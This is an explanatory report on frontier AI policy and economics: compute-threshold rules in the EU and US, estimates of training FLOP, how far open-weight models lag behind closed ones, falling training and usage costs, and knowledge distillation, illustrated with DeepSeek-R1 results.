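C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

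The calculation should include only the parameters used for each token, because the others perform no operations on it. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put DeepSeek-V3 well above the EU's higher threshold, when it is actually at a third of that threshold. The European Commission recommends the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, developers should count the operations the model actually performs.

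The next table classifies both models by these estimates. It also includes Grok 3, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: presumed to have systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU: open-source exemption | Possible, if the licence qualifies | No | No |
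| 2023 executive order's compute line | Below | Below | Above, but the order was gone |
| New York, original version | No, going by its own compute | No | Yes, if the compute cost enough |
| California, New York (amended), Illinois and the federal draft | No | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409, as reported in August | No, because it is open-weight | No, because it is open-weight | Depends on the classified test |

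The EU result for Llama 3.1 405B is only a presumption, which Meta could contest. All three models came out before August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The rules already apply to newer models, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

Few people who fine-tune a model become its provider under EU law, because fine-tuning usually takes too little compute. By the formula, fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens, a lot of text for most companies, takes about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train it. To pass the one-third threshold, a company would need about 5.2 trillion tokens, which is closer to the scale of pretraining than to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

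Kimi K3.1 Pro's total of 2.8 trillion parameters is not enough to determine whether it crosses the higher compute thresholds, because it too uses only some of them for each token. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need about 33 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10²⁶. A model that uses 200 billion would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens.

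When the parameters or tokens are unknown, people can estimate the compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's maximum number of operations per second, and U is the fraction of that maximum it achieved. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP.

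For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission generally counts all computing that improves a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private data with other models. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. Its estimate should be accurate to within 30%, a margin that matters little for Grok 3 but could determine whether a model at 9 × 10²⁴ is counted as over the threshold.

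### How many models are above each line?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that might have. Rijo adds that the 33 models came from 12 developers and that the first was GPT-4, in March 2023. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had published estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Several others, including OpenAI's o3, had no numerical estimate.

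The number of models above compute thresholds will grow quickly if developers keep spending more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP under three sets of assumptions.

| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
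| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | About $1 trillion |

In the median scenario, past trends mostly continue, and the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they were already building.

These numbers leave out some models that a regulator might count. Epoch AI included only notable models, such as those that were highly cited or widely used. It knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable by its standard. It also counted a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made from V3, appear once. The EU's approach is similar, but a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

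*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The lower figure is about three times the number Epoch AI counted in mid-2025.

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold gradually stops identifying the frontier. In its median scenario, Epoch AI expected 235 models to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a "frontier" model, by the start of 2030. It expected only 11 notable models released that year to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Most of the models that California calls "frontier" would then be well behind the leaders, at least in compute.

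### Does compute pick out the right models?

The Center for Data Innovation argues that these thresholds have no strong technical basis. They may impose unnecessary reports and audits on developers whose models pose no unusual danger. They may also miss dangerous models trained with less compute. Raising the thresholds would reduce the unnecessary burden but make them more likely to miss dangerous models.

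The second problem arises partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute, but only Llama's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the two models are about equally capable, it is hard to see why Llama's developer should have stricter duties than DeepSeek-V3's.

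Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, widens the gap between the compute counted for a model and what the model can do. Suppose a teacher that uses 400 billion parameters for each token writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 30 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the student takes another 3.6 × 10²³. The total, which excludes the compute used to train the teacher, is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's higher threshold and a fiftieth of California's. A student that learned from the teacher how to break into computers could therefore fall below every threshold that brings serious duties.

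The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission put a model below the threshold into the stricter tier. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and its developer would not have had to notify anyone. New York's original approach was more direct because it named distilled models in the law, although a regulator may struggle to prove which teacher model a developer used.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question. A developer or customer can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, without changing its weights. The laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not how long it reasons afterwards. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what people can get them to do.

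The main argument for using compute is that developers know it in advance. They have to book chips and plan the data before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. Developers who expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. Benchmark scores come later and depend on how hard the testers try. Unlike a compute threshold, a purely capability-based rule could be avoided by not looking for dangerous abilities, as Anderljung and colleagues feared.

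A developer would also find it hard to misjudge its own training compute or hide it from an auditor with access to its records. Outsiders have much more trouble estimating it. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's higher threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A regulator without the developer's figures could easily make the same mistake.

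Another reply is that rules can depend on the developer as well as the model. California's revenue test keeps small companies out of the strictest tier, which addresses much of the complaint about unnecessary burdens. But while revenue helps show whether a company can afford to comply, it is a poor measure of how risky its models are. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's most dangerous models and have lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one.

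The Center for Data Innovation would replace compute with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would update regularly. This would be closer to what lawmakers care about. But somebody still has to decide which models to test before anyone knows what they can do, and compute is useful for that. Using a compute threshold to choose which models to test, and the test results to determine which duties apply, seems better than relying on either alone. The EU's rebuttable presumption comes closest to this, though the developer has to make the case for an exemption.

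Any threshold lawmakers choose will need updating. California's law only requires officials to reassess its definition each year, while the Commission can change the EU's thresholds itself through a "delegated act" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It has been slow to use that power. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported in August 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans the next month. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

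By April 2026, experts and several EU governments had called for a change to the threshold, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act that May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards, and says it postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Rijo still gave the systemic-risk threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP that month.

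## How long does a model stay at the frontier?

Few models keep first place for more than a couple of months. Between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, five American models came out that each scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the one before, starting with GPT-5.2 Pro and ending with GPT-5.5 Pro. By Epoch AI's published scores, none of the first four can have led for more than eight weeks. Each beat its predecessor by less than two points, well within the uncertainty, so the exact order is doubtful.

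A model that loses first place usually stays in the leading group for a while. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, it still counts as part of that group for 12 months after a better model is widely released. Most people are affected more by how soon they can get the same capability elsewhere, for example from a model they can download. This delay is a capability lag, the time between one group of models reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones.

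### Measuring the lag

To measure a lag, take the follower's score and find the first day on which any leader scored at least as high. The formula in yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is

gap = D − T,

where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model reached the follower's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

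A follower's lag is therefore smallest at release, and the average over all days is higher. Raschka's figures at release range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, which does not suggest a steady trend.

These figures measure only past lags. On 3 December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on the same index. No open-weight model had matched it, so nobody yet knew how long that would take. The difference in points can also change much faster than the lag. If a leader released a much better model tomorrow, the difference would jump at once, but the lag would be only a day longer.

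### Comparing models that took different tests

Measuring a lag between models requires a scale that works for both old and new ones, and no single benchmark provides it. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score close to zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent models would both get nearly full marks on an old one. Different developers also test their models on different benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

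score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that runs from 0 to 1. A model with a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 1 and α = 1, and a hard one has D = 2 and α = 2. Model X has been tested only on the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 1. Model Y has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 27%. Since σ(−1) is about 0.27, 2 × (C − 2) = −1, which gives Y a capability of 1.5 and makes it the better model despite its lower score.

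Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so an algorithm searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. This works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models indirectly even when they share none. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The public index uses a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

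The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Two models with equal scores can therefore have different strengths, and a follower can be three months behind in one subject and nine months behind in another.

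### The newest estimates for open-weight models

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the history of the leading models. On average, the open-weight model was four months and 8 points behind (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points). Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a rather generous test. Epoch AI recalculated its index from repeated random samples of its benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

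A lag of six months fits the 8-point difference better than four. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The four-month figure means only that the open-weight model was plausibly as good as the leader of four months earlier.

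By 1 September 2026 the difference had shrunk to five points, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software. Mozilla also used data from METR, a group that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, to estimate that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

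Forecasts of when open models will catch up with the frontier are unreliable. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line through past lags and found that the lag would reach zero around the date in its title. The post was partly a joke, and it repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks because a single benchmark gives only partial evidence. On 3 December, Raschka measured the lag at 93 days.

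### How soon does it run on a home computer?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for a home computer, so anyone who wants its abilities at home must wait longer, until a much smaller model has them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is more than a year old, but it still suggests that a closed model's developer has only about a year before many people can run something similar at home.

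### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models and has generally found longer lags than the developers' results imply. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

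CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but it estimates the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. A 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

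The difference varied greatly between tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral party. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also found Chinese open-weight models several months behind, at least in cybersecurity.

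The Chinese company Z.ai released the model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Its measured lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers its overall ability and its hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that the model has to attack. The table gives the lag at release.

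| Who made the comparison | What they tested | Which model GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis' index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About four months |
| UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About four months |
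| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About six months |
| UK AISI | Long attacks on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under seven months |

The developer's claim gives the shortest lag. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The long attacks give the longest lag, although UK AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

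For most of 2025, UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, which suggested that open-weight models were catching up. It cautioned that they might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later results were mixed. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. By October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models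 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it comparable to the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

The lead among open-weight models also changes quickly. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. V4 had passed it by April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was probably ahead of V4 by June.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper to train

The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls as developers find better network designs, training methods and data. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image recognition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold fall each year.

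Two entries in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check for language models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell about 2.8-fold a year, or more if we allow for V3's higher score. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but Ho and colleagues also found rates of improvement broadly consistent with earlier research, if somewhat higher.

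Threefold a year is a reasonable round number. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ FLOP when 3ᵗ = 10, which gives t = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. A model just above California's threshold today could therefore have an equally capable successor at the EU's lower threshold in about two years. This would take 2.5 years if the compute fell 2.5-fold a year, and 1.4 years if it fell fivefold.

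The cost of training a model to a given level falls faster than the amount of compute required because chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost about 4.2-fold a year. The measured cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell almost as fast, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year.

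### Why it gets cheaper to use

A developer pays to train a model once, but whoever runs it pays for computing every time someone uses it. That cost falls when a smaller model can do the same work, or when chips and software improve. Competition can also lower the price users pay by reducing the seller's profit.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied a lot between tasks. UK AISI has more recent prices for pairs of models, based on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

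The 45-fold price difference in the second pair arises partly because DeepSeek sells its models very cheaply, so it overstates how far prices fell in those five months. Still, a customer who needed that particular work done could switch and save most of the money.

The price per token can also mislead, so the price of a finished task is a better guide. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, and providers may charge less for input that a model has already processed. DeepSeek V4 Pro charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability. But it charged less for reused input and for output, and CAISI found that it cost less on five of seven benchmarks.

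### Why leaders can stay ahead

Falling costs might seem likely to close the gap. Pilz and colleagues argue that they don't do so by themselves, because the leaders benefit too. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Improvements in f_h and f_a have an *access effect* and a *performance effect*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues took these ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which describes the same two effects when models learn more from less data.

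Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower spends $100 million, and the cost of training a given model falls 4.2-fold a year for both. After about 1.6 years, costs have fallen tenfold and the follower can afford to train the leader's original model. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the follower is still about 1.6 years behind.

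The example assumes that both get the improvements at the same time and that their budgets keep the same ratio. Pilz and colleagues say that in reality the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods private, which both widen the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly describes the long-term course of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

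The gap can close when a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth paying for. Models are also close to the ceiling on some current benchmarks. GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored at least 95% on CAISI's three mathematics tests. Much everyday work has a ceiling too, and Mozilla considers open and closed models equally suitable for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

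Where models compete directly, as they might in financial trading or lawsuits, even a small lead may be worth a great deal. Early leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, because they have a larger network of users or lower costs.

By the same argument, dangerous capabilities should appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and spread later. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Some dangerous capabilities have already spread to open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

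### How far to trust the lag figures

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, because the questions are available to train on. *How far behind are open models* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones, using about 110 results. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. The private tests may also measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But CAISI's results on PortBench also suggest that public benchmarks understate the lag, and Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for this reason. A lag measured on public benchmarks is therefore probably a few months too short.

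Testers' other choices can favour either open-weight or closed models. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI also tested closed models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary users get less help with hacking from those models than the testers did. The practical lag may therefore be shorter for someone who wants to misuse a model.

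Efficiency gains alone do not seem to explain how quickly followers have caught up. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, with almost the same Epoch score. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute. If training efficiency triples each year, better methods would account for a factor of only about 1.7 over that period. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot, which developed Kimi, may be unusually efficient. Tuning to benchmarks could also explain some of the difference, as could distillation, which lets a follower benefit from a leader's training without repeating it.

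The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the leading models. This is plausible, because closed models often refuse hacking requests, which leaves few examples for a model trained on their outputs. If followers do depend on leaders' outputs, a short lag is little evidence of how well they would do without them, and leaders could lengthen the lag by restricting access.

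Unreleased models make the gap between developers larger than public releases suggest. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, its lead is three months longer than the published dates suggest. Limited releases have a similar effect. Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57% in CAISI's test of writing attacks on Chrome's software. The best generally available model in the comparison scored 41%.

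Open-weight developers also hold models back, sometimes only briefly. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. By Raschka's measure, the model was 52 days behind the closed frontier when the service launched and 64 days behind when the weights came out.

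## How does a frontier model become a base that others build on?

By the usual definitions, a frontier model is already a foundation model when its training ends, though people sometimes talk as if it matures into one later. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable *foundation* models. The number of people who build on a model can change after training, and "foundation" in its looser sense refers to this use by others.

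A model can become a common base while it is still at the frontier, because companies start building on a leading closed model as soon as it goes on sale. Some frontier models never become a base for anyone outside the company that trained them.

### Weights, model lines and levels of capability

"Maturing" is also misleading because what spreads is often not the original model, though sometimes it is. For example, anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 has the same weights that Moonshot AI trained and can build on them.

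Many businesses depend instead on a model line, a series of models that a developer sells under one name. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated aliases", names that point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. A travel company that uses one can keep the same name in its software for years while Google replaces the model behind it. The company depends on Google to keep selling a good model under that name, and may not know which weights produced a given response.

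Other developers can also reach a similar level of capability without using a leading model's weights or name. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, although Z.ai had no access to Opus 4.6's weights. Customers who need that level of capability can then choose between suppliers, usually at a lower price.

Work that needed OpenAI's main model in 2024 apparently needs only one of its cheapest in 2026. GPT-4o was the company's main model for much of 2024. In its retirement notices, OpenAI now advises customers who still use GPT-4o to switch to GPT-6 Luna, which it also recommends to users of GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.

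### From internal use to general release

A new model's first users are usually its developer's own staff, who test it and also use it in their work. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, including some unreleased ones, to automate their work. A model can therefore become a base inside one company before it is released.

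Developers decide separately whether to release a model they have built. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer may build a foundation model purely for research. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that risk assessments should determine whether the developer releases the model without restrictions, releases it with safeguards such as extra training to refuse risky requests, or doesn't release it at all. They also wanted developers to repeat the assessment after release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. A developer may also hold a model back for commercial reasons, such as when it costs too much to run or a better one is nearly ready.

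The next step is often a limited release. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company offered approved defenders two levels of access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers, according to the volunteer-run site endoflife.date. These customers can build on the model, but they are too few to make it a common base.

Some models never get past this stage. Anthropic's public retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, lists Claude Mythos Preview as deprecated from 9 June 2026, meaning it still works but Anthropic no longer recommends it. The capability reached the public in a different model, Claude Fable 5, which has different safeguards and which WinBuzzer (2026) describes as Mythos-class.

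General release means that almost anyone can use the model, through an app, an API or a download. Anderljung and colleagues note that these channels are not specific to any industry, so one release can put a model into many kinds of product at once. A chip shortage can delay general release, as Moonshot found in July 2026, and a government can reverse it for a closed model.

### How distillation makes smaller versions

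Most products don't need the best model available. A company that sorts a million emails a day cares more about cost and speed, so developers also sell smaller models, which they often make by distillation. Toner gives the example of Gemini Flash, which Google distils from larger Gemini models.

The original method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which contain more information than the right answer alone. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a", and that only three next words are possible:

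| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| mug | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| glass | 10% | 20% | 30% |

If the next word in the training text is "cup", ordinary training favours Student B, which gave "cup" a higher probability. But Student B also gave "glass" three times the probability of "mug", an error that the teacher's probabilities correct and this one sentence does not.

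In symbols, a network first gives each possible word i a raw score z_i and then converts the scores to probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, for example, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, so the student learns more from the teacher's opinion of unlikely words. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

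L = α × T² × Σ_i p_i ln(p_i ÷ q_i) − (1 − α) × ln s.

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and s is the student's probability, at temperature 1, for the actual next word. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between imitating the teacher and learning from the text. The factor T² keeps the first term from shrinking as the temperature rises.

With T = 1, the sum in the first part is 0.04 for Student A and 0.22 for Student B, so imitation favours Student A. The second part alone gives 0.69 for Student A and 0.51 for Student B.

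Hinton and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network learned from the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

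Outsiders usually can't use this method on a closed model, because the service returns text and at most a few of the probabilities. They can still train on the teacher's written answers. If x is the question and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

This is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on text, except that a model wrote the text. Each answer contains much less information than a full set of probabilities, but using many answers makes up for some of this. If the teacher writes "mug" in 30% of similar sentences, the student will learn roughly that probability. Toner says that distillation is commonly used today to produce training data this way.

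The person collecting the teacher model's answers can also discard bad ones. When a computer can check the answers, the student model may be trained only on the correct ones.

### What DeepSeek's 2025 experiment found

The best-known test of training on written answers is in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). R1 is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, with wrong answers removed, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

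AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, the science test, offers four choices for each question. These were some of the results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
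| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version), for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of its teacher's ability in mathematics with about a twentieth of the parameters. For the reinforcement learning row, DeepSeek took the same base model and, instead of showing it R1's solutions, trained it by trial and error on problems for more than 10,000 steps. That model did much worse than the student. For a model of this size, imitating a strong teacher worked better than learning to reason by trial and error, and took less computing power.

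The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics, but its score on the science questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Worked solutions can teach a small model to reason through competition problems, but they seem much less able to give it knowledge it didn't learn in pretraining. The two smallest Qwen students also started from models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which probably helped. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a distilled model can replace its teacher.

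DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

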